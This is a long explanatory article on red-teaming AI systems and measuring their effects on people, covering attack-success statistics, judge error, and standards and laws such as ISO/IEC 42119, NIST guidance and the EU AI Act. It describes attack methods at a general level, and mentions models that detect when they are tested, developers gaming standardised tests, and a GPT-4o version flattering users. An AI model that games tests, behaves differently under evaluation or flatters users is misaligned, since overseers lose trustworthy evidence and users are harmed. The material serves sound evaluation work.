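# Red-teaming AI systems and measuring their effects on people: which protocols are standardised and which are not

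## What red-teaming and human-impact measurement are, and what a protocol has to fix

Red-teaming an AI system means testing it by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. Human-impact measurement means finding out how a system affects its users or other people. Developers use both when deciding whether to release a model, and regulators use both when deciding what to require of developers. A protocol is a set of written instructions exact enough for a second team to repeat a test and compare results. Much red-teaming and human-impact measurement has no such protocol, so the results are hard to compare.

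Chu and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B Chat, a chatbot model from Meta, 160 requests that they had written to break AI companies' usage policies. They sent each request once, and the model complied with 31% of them. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sent the same model each of those requests fifty times and counted a request as a failure if any of the fifty answers complied, which gave a failure rate of 83%.

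The second team allowed fifty attempts instead of one. They also ran the model at a high temperature (the setting that controls how random its answers are) and used a different judge, the person or program that decides whether an answer counts as a failure. A protocol would have fixed all of this in advance, along with the attacker's goal and level of access, which happened to be the same for both teams.

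Red-teaming exercises vary a great deal in what they look for and in the time and access they give testers. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) looked at six exercises, five by AI companies and one at the hacker conference DEF CON. Some teams looked for risks to national security, others for anything "harmful". Crowdworkers had a time limit and could only send messages to the model, while invited experts had more time and sometimes a version of the model without its safeguards. Some of the testers with a time limit kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, so a failure rate from such a team mostly reflects the easy targets.

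### Origins and definitions

The "red" in "red-teaming" comes from Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in the early nineteenth century, with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the history from there to the Cold War, when the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency brought the practice into computing by asking independent evaluators to attack classified systems before a real intruder did. In the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" to do similar work. AI developers borrowed the term later, and it spread fast. DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time less than a year after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

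AI red-teaming has lost some of the discipline of computer-security red-teaming. A computer-security red team normally starts with a "pre-engagement" stage, in which it agrees scope and rules with the system's owner. This is where a team would write down its protocol. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, compared 99 papers on AI red-teaming with 69 on the security kind. They found no AI paper that reported this stage, and no security paper that reported attacking an AI component. Majumdar and his co-authors argue that red-teaming used to be an exercise in questioning a whole plan, and that AI developers have shrunk it to a search for flaws in a finished model. They may well be right that the broader version is more useful, but the narrow one is much easier to repeat, so broader red-teaming would to some extent make results less comparable.

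The official definitions have also diverged over whether red-teaming involves an adversary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary has an entry for each sense. The entry for *red team*, which comes from national-security computing, describes a group that imitates a potential adversary's attack on an organisation, in its working environment, to improve the defence. The entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming* describes a "structured testing effort" that looks for flaws and vulnerabilities, often with the developer's help and under controlled conditions, but does not include an adversary. In the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025), the purpose is to check whether the countermeasures hold up against an adversary.

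These differences affect what counts as red-teaming. Suppose a tester notices that a chatbot gives worse legal advice in Welsh than in English. She has found a flaw, so she has been red-teaming under NIST's AI definition, but probably not under the other two, since nobody attacked anything. The NIST wording matches that of a 2023 US executive order, since revoked. Feffer and colleagues objected at the time that it left open who should take part, with what resources, and how anyone should document the findings. The lexicon of the CDAO, the US Defense Department's digital and AI office, calls red-teaming an "evolving term", which is honest but a poor basis for law. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns regulators that a testing requirement without a shared definition will be "wide open for interpretation".

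### Finding failures and measuring how often they occur

A tester who gets a chatbot to write working malware has shown that it can happen, however many attempts it took. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof" and do not object to it. But measuring how often a system fails requires a defined population of attempts, a sample from that population, and a judge whose error rate the team knows.

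The chance that an attack succeeds at least once in many tries can be far higher than its chance of succeeding on a single try. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. When *p* is 1%, that chance is about 39% for fifty tries and 98% for 392, the number of tries behind one published figure that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined. Someone defending against a patient attacker needs to know the chance over many tries, while the single-try chance is the relevant one for what an ordinary user will meet. Both are often published as an "attack success rate".

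Finding no failures in testing is weak evidence that a system is safe. A system that fails once in a hundred tries will still get through 300 tries without a failure about 5% of the time. That figure assumes the tries are a random sample from the right population, which red-teamers' attempts seldom are. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, 2026), to which more than a hundred researchers and officials contributed, treats the worst behaviour that testers find as only a lower bound on the worst a system can do. Its example is a version of GPT-4o from April 2025. OpenAI's tests reportedly missed how readily the model flattered people, and it went on to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm.

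A larger sample does not correct a judge's errors. Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case in which two systems each fail half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. The judge's errors lean towards missing real failures on the first system and towards false alarms on the second. The measured failure rates are 46% and 60%, so the first system looks safer even though both fail equally often.

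### Five methods and the questions they suit

Red-teaming is one of several ways to learn about a system, and much confusion comes from using the result of one method to answer a question that calls for another. The last column of the table applies each method to the GPT-4o problem of a chatbot that flatters its users.

| Method | Question it suits | For a chatbot that flatters |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | How does the model score on a fixed set of tasks, compared with other models? | With how many of 500 false statements does it agree? |
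| Red-team exercise | Can someone make the system fail, and how? | Can a tester get it to endorse stopping a prescribed medicine? |
| Field test | What happens when people use the system for ordinary purposes in realistic conditions? | How often do users meet flattery in a normal week, and what do they do next? |
| Randomised trial | What difference does the system make to people? | Do people assigned the flattering version decide worse than people assigned another? |
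| Impact assessment | Whom may the system affect, how, and what will the organisation do about it? | Which users are most exposed, and who acts if complaints rise? |

The first two methods need no users, which makes them quick but limits what they can reveal. Dependence on a chatbot builds up over weeks and may not show in any single answer, so a red-teamer with an afternoon and a list of forbidden topics is unlikely to see it. Field tests observe real use, but without a comparison group they cannot show what would have happened anyway. Randomised trials supply that comparison. The best-known kind is the human uplift study, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as a comparison between people who have AI access for a task and people on some baseline, such as the internet without AI. An impact assessment is a written analysis that produces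 no new data, so it can be no better than the evidence available from the other four methods.

### Construct and validity

A construct is what a tester wants to measure, as distinct from the score the test produces. Validity is how far the score supports the conclusion someone draws from it. Chouldechova and colleagues give a deliberately silly example in which a team defines unsafe behaviour as any answer that contains the word "hibiscus". A computer could apply this precise definition without error, and every team would get the same count, but the count would have nothing to do with safety.

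Some of the 160 "harmful" requests in the Llama test were harmless. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which doesn't violate any company's policy on any reasonable reading. Of the ten requests under "political activities", Chouldechova and colleagues judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly harmless. The 31% and the 83% therefore both count some answers to harmless questions as failures, and agreeing on the number of attempts would not fix this.

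In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who build or evaluate red-teaming datasets. They concluded that practitioners define what counts as harm, through their choice of prompts, categories and metrics, more than they discover it. It seems better to respond by having testers state their definition of harm before they start, so that others can dispute it, than by giving up on standards.

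### Standards for a process, a measurement and a report

NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) defines a standard as a written set of rules or guidelines for repeated use that rests on consensus and has a recognised body's approval. The definition comes from ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies. A guide from a company or an agency may not meet this definition, even if it is excellent. Such documents also differ in what they fix, and people who call for "a red-teaming standard" don't always say which kind they mean.

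A process standard sets out the steps to take. The Japanese guide is not a standard but takes the same form, with fifteen steps from the decision to launch a red team to the follow-up after the fixes. Two teams could complete all fifteen and still attack different things and put in different amounts of effort, because the steps require attack scenarios without supplying them. NIST has proposed something similar for AI testing in general. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the draft gives organisations four stages for building their own evaluations, as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests. The red-teaming draft now with ISO and IEC, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, likewise covers planning, conduct and documentation.

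A measurement standard is a document that specifies what number to produce and how, including the requests, the number of tries at each, the judge, the formula and the margin of error. (NIST uses the term for physical references such as a calibrated weight.) Little in AI testing is standardised this way. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) has published best practices, but they cover only automated evaluations of models, in which software does the grading. Benchmarks are easier to standardise than red-teaming or human-impact measurement, yet in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments that closed in March 2026, NIST acknowledged that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

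A reporting standard specifies what to disclose. The Singapore International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety calls for evaluation reports to cover the system version, the test environment, the task, how testers elicited the behaviour, the criteria for success, and the assumptions that link what testers saw to the risk. Practice fell well short of that in the six cases Feffer and colleagues examined. The organisers published specific examples of harmful output in only three of them.

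A field can have any of these standards without the others. Every laboratory could use the same benchmark and scoring script, which would be a measurement standard, without sharing a process for choosing the benchmark or rules about what to publish. Reporting seems the easiest place to start. Readers who know how many tries produced the 31% and the 83% won't mistake them for rival estimates, even if nobody has agreed on the right number of tries.

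### Five questions about readiness

Standardising too early can also do harm. In its July 2024 plan, NIST warns that a standard that gets ahead of the science may prove "unhelpful, counterproductive, or even technically incoherent". The plan sorts topics into three tiers. Testing methods and metrics are in the top tier, for topics where standards are urgently needed and the science is ready, though the plan adds that some sub-topics need more study. Testing datasets are one tier lower. NIST's later remark that practices are only beginning to emerge suggests that the caveat applied to much of the topic. Because whole topics are too coarse a unit, the five questions below apply to one method at a time. They were written for this reference and do not come from a standards body.

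1. Is the construct agreed? *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), a framework for judging AI evaluations, begins by separating claims about a criterion from claims about a construct. Whether an agent deleted a file is a criterion, and two observers can check it. Whether a chatbot is manipulative is a construct, and they may need to argue about it first.

2. Do independent teams get the same result? The test is to hand two teams the same instructions and the same system, and see. Often the instructions aren't there to hand over: when Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the jailbreaking literature, they frequently found success rates with ambiguous definitions and no published code for the calculation.

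3. Is the error known? Part of it is chance, which statistics can handle. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), writing for NIST, use statistical models to put uncertainty ranges on benchmark results and to separate the sources of variation. The other part is bias, such as the lopsided judge above, and for that a team has to check the judge against trusted human decisions, separately for each system under test.

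4. Does the method survive a change of model? A judge that works on one model can stumble on the next. Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, had a way of answering safely that two different judges frequently marked as harmful, a mistake they rarely made with other models. Newer models raise a worse difficulty, since some can tell when they are under test. The evaluation group Apollo Research saw so much of this in Claude 4.6 that it concluded its tests could not give reliable evidence of how well aligned the model was.

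5. Can ordinary testers afford it? A method that only a handful of laboratories can run may be good science, but as a standard it would shut out small developers and most outside auditors. Money is only part of the cost. The Japan AI Safety Institute cautions that red-teaming takes a high level of expertise. Access can be a barrier too: setting a language model to red-team itself usually requires, as Feffer and colleagues found, full access to the model's parameters, which a tester working through a company's ordinary interface does not have.

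## What existing standards, guides and laws require

European law already requires adversarial testing of AI systems, but no international standard for how to do it has been published. ISO and IEC are drafting a specification. In the meantime, teams can follow a general specification for AI testing, a European security standard, or one of several guides from agencies and industry groups, though none of these would make one team's results comparable with another's.

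### The ISO/IEC 42119 series

ISO and IEC are publishing a series of documents on testing AI, numbered 42119. The parts relevant here are technical specifications (TS), which the two bodies publish while a subject is still developing and which need less consensus than an International Standard. Following them is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it.

The general part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2*, was published in November 2025. It explains how to apply ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, a family of software testing standards, to AI. Testers first list what could go wrong with a system, then choose tests to match those risks. Some of these tests are specific to AI, such as checks on the quality of training data. Because the document contains requirements as well as advice, a company can claim to conform to it. But it has no section on red-teaming, and a developer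 could probably conform without red-teaming its chatbot. The introduction leaves red-teaming to Part 7 and generative AI to Part 8. It describes both parts in the present tense, but they were still being drafted in the summer of 2026.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* is the red-teaming draft. The responsible committee registered the project on 15 April 2025. In late August 2026 it was still an approved work item, which is stage 20 in ISO's numbering; publication is stage 60. According to Asia Business Daily's *ETRI Leads International Standards for AI Safety and Trustworthiness*, ETRI, a South Korean state research institute, proposed the project and supplies its editor.

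The scope ISO/IEC have registered covers terminology, the identification of risks and attack routes, methods for planning and carrying out an exercise, procedures for documenting and reporting the findings, and advice on where red-teaming belongs in a system's life cycle. The guidance is meant to be "technology-agnostic" and apply to all types of AI system, including chatbots, credit-scoring models and car vision systems. It is therefore very unlikely to become a measurement standard, because a rule about how many times to send each prompt would be useless to someone testing a lane-detection camera.

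Part 7 is also meant to align "as appropriate" with the 29119 test processes, which have three levels. At the organisational level a company sets its testing policy, at the management level someone plans, monitors and closes a round of testing, and at the dynamic level testers design tests, set up the environment, run the tests and report incidents. A red-team exercise fits these levels fairly well. A rule that every major release needs a red team would be organisational policy. The threat model (who might attack, with what access, skill and aim) would go in the test plan. Writing an attack scenario would count as test design, and each successful attack would be written up as an incident report. An auditor who already knows 29119 could then follow a red team's files.

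The 29119 processes are a worse fit for deciding when a red team has finished testing. A software tester can report having exercised 90% of the branches in a program, but a red team can't report a similar percentage because nobody can list all the ways of asking a chatbot for something it should refuse. The processes do allow unscripted testing, but a red team will usually stop because it has run out of time or money.

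In a 2026 paper, ETRI researchers described two matters that the drafters had not settled. One was whether red-teaming is meant to find failures or to measure how often they occur. Until the drafters settle this, they cannot tell testers when to change an attack. Suppose a tester gets a half-successful answer on the third attempt and sees how to improve the attack. She should change it at once if she is looking for failures, but finish the planned attempts first if she is measuring a failure rate, because changing the attack partway would spoil the measurement.

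The drafters had also not agreed whether to test a model or a complete system. The same model may sit behind a strict content filter in one product and have access to a user's email in another. Testing the bare model doesn't cover the filter, but a result for the whole product may be out of date as soon as the company changes the filter. The registered scope refers to AI systems throughout. But the European Union's main legal duty to do adversarial testing, described below, applies to models, so a specification written only for systems would be an awkward way to meet it.

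ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* would be narrower, covering the quality, including the safety, of generative systems that take text and return text. Singapore proposed it and announced it on 20 April 2026 while hosting the committee's plenary meeting (InDiplomacy, 2026). InDiplomacy prematurely called it a new international standard. In June, ISO/IEC still listed it at stage 20, with a first draft from the working group.

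The proposers limit red-teaming to attacks made through prompts. This leaves out data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, and model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's answers. They justify the project by saying that current methods are "fragmented" and that a common approach would make results reproducible and easier to compare. Yet they also rule out "specific quantitative technical details (e.g. minimum number of prompts)". It is hard to see how results could be reproducible and comparable without such details, since the two Llama 2 teams described earlier could both conform to a specification that sets no number of tries and their results would still be far apart. Part 8 would help only if it made both teams disclose how many tries they made.

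### NIST and the international network of testing institutes

NIST's documents on AI testing are voluntary guidance, not standards in the ISO/IEC sense. The Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1, finalised in July 2024) lists twelve risks and many suggested actions. It describes red teams made up of members of the public, experts, a mixture of the two, or people working with an AI system, but gives no procedure for any of them. AI 100-2 (latest edition March 2025) is a taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. Teams can use it to refer to attacks by common names.

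AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations of language models, is the closest NIST has come to a measurement protocol. It is an initial public draft, and NIST took comments on it until 31 March 2026. Its statistical advice concerns how to score results. NIST's other recent draft, TEVV-Athlon (from "test, evaluation, verification and validation"), is instead a framework for organisations to build their own tests. ANSI reported that NIST sought comments on it in August 2026. The framework may well produce better tests for each organisation, but it won't make one organisation's results comparable with another's.

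Governments have also tried to agree on testing practice through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which completed its first best-practice document in July 2026. Its ten members, listed in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. The document covers the most mechanical part of AI testing. It excludes red-teaming, even the parts that software can run, such as checking whether a model refuses forbidden requests. It also excludes tests of agents (AI systems that take actions with tools over many steps) and the interpretation of results.

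### The European security standard and the practitioners' guides

ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, published EN 304 223 in late 2025. This full European Standard sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems, and it goes further than the ISO/IEC series by making testing compulsory for anyone who claims to conform. *Europe's New AI Security Standard* (Woolslayer, 2026) explains that the standard's "shall" clauses are mandatory for conformity, while its "should" clauses are recommendations. Developers must test a system's security before releasing it, and operators are expected to test it again before deploying it. A major update counts as a new release. The testing must cover misuse, manipulation and attempts to extract sensitive information. The standard encourages the use of independent testers.

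Woolslayer works for HackerOne, which sells red-teaming, so he has an interest in presenting the standard as strongly requiring red-teaming. But he is clear that EN 304 223 is not a legal requirement. He expects it to influence regulators, auditors and buyers, and national bodies are due to adopt it by late 2026. An auditor could use such clauses to check that a company tested its system under attack, but two companies could meet them with quite different attacks. Because EN 304 223 is a security standard, it is of little use for finding out whether a chatbot makes its users lonelier.

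The practitioners' guides describe the work in more detail. The newest is *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), which OWASP, a non-profit community for software security, published in October. It divides an exercise into eight phases. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published its *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* in 2025. Two more guides come from government bodies. The Japan AI Safety Institute's guide has fifteen steps. South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT issued a guideline on operating AI red teams in July 2026, according to MLex's *South Korea issues guidelines on AI-related cyber threats, red-teaming practices* (2026). All four are voluntary process guides that no recognised standards body has approved.

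No document in the table below binds anyone by itself.

| Document | Status | What it fixes | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS 42119-2, ISO/IEC | Published November 2025 | Process for testing AI in general | A customer wants conformity with an ISO/IEC document |
| TS 42119-7, ISO/IEC | Draft, stage 20 in August 2026 | Process and reporting for red-teaming | Not yet available |
| TS 42119-8, ISO/IEC | Draft, stage 20 in June 2026 | Process and documentation for text-based generative AI | Not yet available |
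| AI 600-1, NIST | Final, July 2024 | Suggested actions for managing risk | Deciding which risks of generative AI to cover |
| AI 100-2, NIST | Final, latest edition March 2025 | Vocabulary for attacks and defences | Writing a threat model or naming an attack |
| AI 800-2, NIST | Initial public draft, 2026 | Process for automated benchmarks | Running a benchmark alongside a red team |
| Best practices, International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Published July 2026 | Process for automated evaluations | The same, with an eye to several governments |
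| EN 304 223, ETSI | Published late 2025 | Security requirements, including a duty to test | Selling or operating AI systems in Europe |
| Red Teaming Manual, OWASP | Version 1.0, October 2026 | Process in eight phases | Attacking an application or agent |
| Agentic guide, Cloud Security Alliance | Published 2025 | Process for testing agents | Attacking an agent with access to tools |
| Methodology guide, Japan AI Safety Institute | Published, 2025 edition | Process in fifteen steps | Setting up a red team for the first time |
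| Red-team guideline, South Korea | Issued July 2026 | Process for operating a red team | Working in South Korea |

For most teams, the sensible choice at present is one of the practitioners' guides, with AI 100-2 for vocabulary. Whichever guide they follow, they will themselves have to write down the number of tries, the model's settings and the judge.

Fewer documents cover measuring effects on people. ISO/IEC 42005 deals with impact assessment and NIST AI 800-4 with monitoring after release, but neither is a protocol for an experiment. NIST's 2024 standards plan reviewed the projects of the ISO/IEC committee on AI and found that few were about measurement and none addressed "monitoring and measuring societal outcomes and impacts of deployed AI systems".

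### What the law asks for

The EU AI Act contains the most explicit duty to carry out adversarial testing. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". A model is presumed to fall in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers must evaluate these models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including documented adversarial testing. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers for breaking it since August 2026.

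The Act defines more than sixty terms, but not adversarial testing. An annex on technical documentation gives red-teaming as an example of adversarial testing but doesn't define red-teaming either. Standardised protocols don't yet exist, at least for red-teaming, as the state of Part 7 shows, so legislators required providers to follow documents that standards bodies had not yet produced. If a provider let two contractors test its model however they liked for an afternoon and wrote up what they found, it would have conducted and documented adversarial testing in the ordinary sense of the words. A regulator who thought this inadequate would have to rely on the phrase "state of the art".

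The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills part of this gap. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. A provider may rely on the code to show that it complies with the Act until a European harmonised standard is ready, while one that doesn't must show compliance by some other adequate means. The chapter on safety and security lists red-teaming as one possible method of evaluation, together with benchmarks, human uplift studies and several others. It requires evaluations to be rigorous, which includes being reproducible and having internal and external validity. (Internal validity means that the result is sound for the conditions of the test, and external validity that it carries over to conditions outside it.)

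These are good requirements, and they give a regulator much more to work with than Article 55 alone. But they don't specify an attack budget, a judge or a formula, so two signatories could both satisfy the code and publish figures that no one can compare. The code also requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation, one of its four named risks. This covers effects on people, while the rest of the code deals mostly with dangerous capabilities. The code doesn't set a protocol for assessing manipulation or for red-teaming.

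California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. It requires large developers of frontier models, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of those assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers choose which tests to run. The state can penalise a developer for breaking the promises in its own framework, which gives developers some reason to promise little. The framework must also describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". Once ISO and IEC publish Part 7, large developers in California would presumably have to explain what they do about it, which would give a voluntary document some legal weight.

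New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep records of their tests detailed enough for third parties to replicate the procedure, which comes close to requiring a protocol in the sense used here. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that made the act similar to California's text, which has no such requirement.

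A federal executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a framework for testing advanced models before release, and the White House had completed it by early August. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the government invites developers to take part voluntarily in the tests, which measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. This is a much narrower question than whether someone can make the model misbehave. A capability test would rightly rate a model as dangerous if it were highly capable of hacking, even if it refused every request to hack and a test of its safeguards therefore rated it as safe.

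The arrangement may not be fully voluntary in practice. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that it amounts to licensing, because the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw two models. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that officials would not disclose details, so nobody else can use the tests as a model for now. Some secrecy about hacking tests is reasonable, but outsiders can't repeat or criticise the tests without seeing the protocol.

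### The dispute over standardising now

In the subtitle of a 2024 paper, Feffer and colleagues asked whether red-teaming is a "silver bullet or security theater", the latter meaning a precaution that makes people feel safer without making them much safer. They found so little agreement about what red-teaming involves that a company could call almost any testing red-teaming and offer it as the answer to almost any worry. Article 55 seems open to this abuse.

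The paper criticises vague demands for red-teaming and offers a bank of questions for a team to answer before, during and after an exercise, such as who the testers are, what resources they have and what they will report. These questions are already most of the way to a reporting standard, so the paper is not a case against standards. A formal process standard could still make an ineffective exercise look more convincing. An auditor who checks a process looks at whether the company wrote a plan, held the exercise and filed a report, and a company with weak attackers could pass all three checks and receive a certificate.

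Critics also fear lock-in, where a standard fixes a method that soon becomes outdated. Part 8, for example, covers systems that take and return text, and it has not been published yet. By the time the White House finished its framework this summer, rogue AI agents had already broken into real companies, which a text-to-text assessment would not cover. ISO normally reviews a technical specification after three years, and three years ago the leading model was GPT-4.

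One objection to standardised tests is that developers will learn to pass them. Volkswagen did this by programming its diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test, whose conditions were public and fixed, and to run cleanly only during it. Similarly, a developer who knows which prompts a standard contains can train a model to refuse only those prompts. This can also happen unintentionally, because published prompts end up in training data. Some models can already detect when they are being tested, which makes the problem worse. However, an independent road test exposed Volkswagen, and its results were damning because they could be compared with an official figure.

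The defenders' main argument, made by Part 8's proposers, is that results from inconsistent methods can't be compared and give people little reason to trust them. Auditors also need a written requirement to check a company against. Lane (2026), in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report written for NIST, notes that widely adopted standards save companies, especially small ones, the cost of showing conformity with many different sets of rules. Lane adds that governments can also use technical standards to keep foreign competitors out of a market.

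The defenders seem to have the better case on reporting and the critics on content. The objections about lock-in and gaming apply to fixed prompts and pass marks, but they hardly apply to a rule that a team must publish how many times it tried each request and who judged the answers.

### How to tell whether a standard works

Both sides are predicting what a standard would do, and there is very little evidence to test their predictions. Lane found almost no earlier work on whether standards of any kind achieve their goals, partly because standards bodies tend to treat publication as the goal. There is no shared method for evaluating standards, so she outlines one based on how social and medical programmes are evaluated.

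An evaluator starts with a theory of change, an account of how the standard should lead to the result people want. For a red-teaming standard, the theory might be that experts agree on a text, testers adopt it, their results become comparable, and developers and regulators make better decisions about release. Each step can fail separately. Lane treats adoption as the main outcome to watch, since a standard that nobody uses can't have any effect. Sales, downloads, citations and surveys give some indication of adoption, though a company may buy a standard and ignore it.

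The evaluator then has to estimate the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the standard. Take an invented example in which pairs of teams that test the same system report failure rates 50 percentage points apart on average. A year after a standard appears, the pairs that follow it are only 20 points apart. It would be tempting to credit the standard with an improvement of 30 points. But suppose that pairs of teams that ignored the standard also moved closer, from 50 points apart to 35, because everyone's software got better. The standard then accounts for 15 points:

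(50 − 20) − (50 − 35) = 15

This calculation, known as difference in differences, assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the standard. Lane warns that companies that choose to adopt a standard may differ from the rest in other ways. A company that volunteers for a red-teaming standard probably already has a better red team, and may be improving faster too. For someone choosing between Part 7 and the OWASP manual, the useful comparison is between those two rather than between either one and no standard.

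Closer agreement between teams would not show that the standard had made anyone safer, because the teams might all be using the same weak attacks. An evaluator would also want to measure an outcome that matters in itself, such as the number of serious failures found after release that testing should have caught. That number is harder to measure than agreement, and Lane's general warning about construct validity applies to it.

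She recommends collecting data before a standard takes effect, which is still possible for Part 7. ISO and IEC could give the draft to randomly chosen red teams and have other teams test the same system with their current methods. Random selection would avoid the bias that could arise if better teams volunteered to use the draft. If the teams with the draft agreed with one another no more closely than the other teams did, the drafters could still change the text.

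## Planning and running a red-team exercise

Much of the work in a red-team exercise comes before the first attack. The organisers have to decide whether the test is worth doing, state which risks concern them, choose the testers and agree what to do if the test causes damage. The main process documents cover mostly the same tasks but divide them differently. The table compares the Japan AI Safety Institute's fifteen steps with OWASP's eight phases and the registered scope of the ISO/IEC draft. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the OWASP manual, described the manual's phases when its draft went out for comment in July.

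| Work | Japan AI Safety Institute | OWASP | ISO/IEC draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide to test, set the scope, find people and money | Steps 1–3 | Planning and scoping | Planning |
| Prepare the environment and agree emergency rules | Steps 4–5 | Planning and scoping | Planning |
| Study the system, identify risks, design attacks | Steps 6–7 | Reconnaissance; surface mapping | Planning |
| Attack, keep records, clean up | Steps 8–10 | Exploitation; persistence and escalation | Carrying out |
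| Work out how serious the findings are and report them | Steps 11–13 | Impact; evaluation and reporting | Documenting and reporting |
| Fix and retest | Steps 14–15 | Remediation | Not in the registered scope |

All three guides put planning before attacking and treat the written report as part of the exercise. OWASP's guide devotes a phase to whether a successful attack outlasts a single chat session, for example by corrupting an agent's memory. The Japanese guide has separate steps for emergencies and for cleaning up afterwards. A team following either of these two guides can easily borrow these parts from the other.

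### From the decision to the attack scenarios

Under the Japanese guide, the product's managers include red-teaming in the project proposal, with its purpose, schedule and cost, and senior management decides whether to approve it. The first exercise normally comes before release. Later ones follow when something changes, such as the safeguards, the model's training, the questions users ask or the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives the model). Without these triggers, a company could easily keep relying on a March result for a product it changed in June. The proposal should also name the decision that depends on the result, because a team advising on a launch needs different evidence from one looking for bugs to fix.

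The next step is to define the threat model. The Japan AI Safety Institute lists outsiders who come in over the internet, employees and contractors, and administrators with special privileges as possible attackers. A threat model can also include people who are not hostile. For a chatbot that answers health questions, the most likely cause of trouble is a frightened user who keeps rephrasing the same question until the answer is reassuring.

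A risk scenario describes what could go wrong, in which part of the system, and with what consequences. In the Japanese procedure, a red-teamer points out a weak spot, engineers judge how feasible an attack is and how far the damage could spread, and managers estimate the cost. The guide's example is a system that runs computer commands written by a language model, where a malicious prompt might lead to a command that shuts everything down. The guide lists lost sales, a damaged reputation, a lower share price and lawsuits as the consequences. These are all losses to the company, so a team whose product advises the public should add harm to users. The guide also suggests inventing typical users, which makes it easier to imagine what people will type.

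An attack scenario is the plan for bringing about one of these risks, including where the attacker gets in and which techniques to combine. The Japan AI Safety Institute divides it into three questions: whether a harmful input can get past the input checks, whether the model will then produce a harmful output, and whether that output will get past the output checks and do damage. Answering each question separately is useful because if the model produces a harmful output and the last filter catches it, the user is safe, but the developer should know that only that filter prevented the harm.

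A red team usually has more attack scenarios than time to run them, so it ranks them. It also drops any that raise ethical, legal or social problems. It still includes the high-risk scenarios it drops in the report, which is a good rule because readers might otherwise assume the system had passed them.

### The target and the testers' access

A team can attack the bare model, the finished product or an agent. Testing the bare model makes sense for a company that sells it to many developers, because the company can't foresee every product they will build. When deciding whether to launch one product, it is better to test that product. Sinha and colleagues point out that attackers target the weakest part of a system, whether or not it involves AI, and that parts safe on their own can be unsafe in combination. A system can also be secure with an insecure model inside it if the controls around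 the model are good enough. *Planning AI red teaming*, a training module for developers, recommends testing both the model and the application, with and without safeguards.

In a "black-box" test, testers have only public access, like an outside attacker. In a "white-box" test, they can see the design, the system prompt or the model's internal values. This lets them find weaknesses faster, including some that an insider or a very patient outsider might find eventually. Teams often can't choose between the two. The Japan AI Safety Institute notes that a company that rents a commercial model can basically do only black-box tests on it. The licence may also cap the number of queries, which limits how precisely the team can measure a failure rate.

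Testing a model with its safeguards removed shows what it would do if they failed, but not how likely they are to fail. Running the same attacks with and without the safeguards is more informative. If 80 of 200 attacks succeed without the safeguards and 10 of those 80 still succeed with them, the safeguards stopped seven in eight of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. This overstates the protection if the testers wrote the attacks without the safeguards in mind, because a real attacker would adapt to them.

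### The testers

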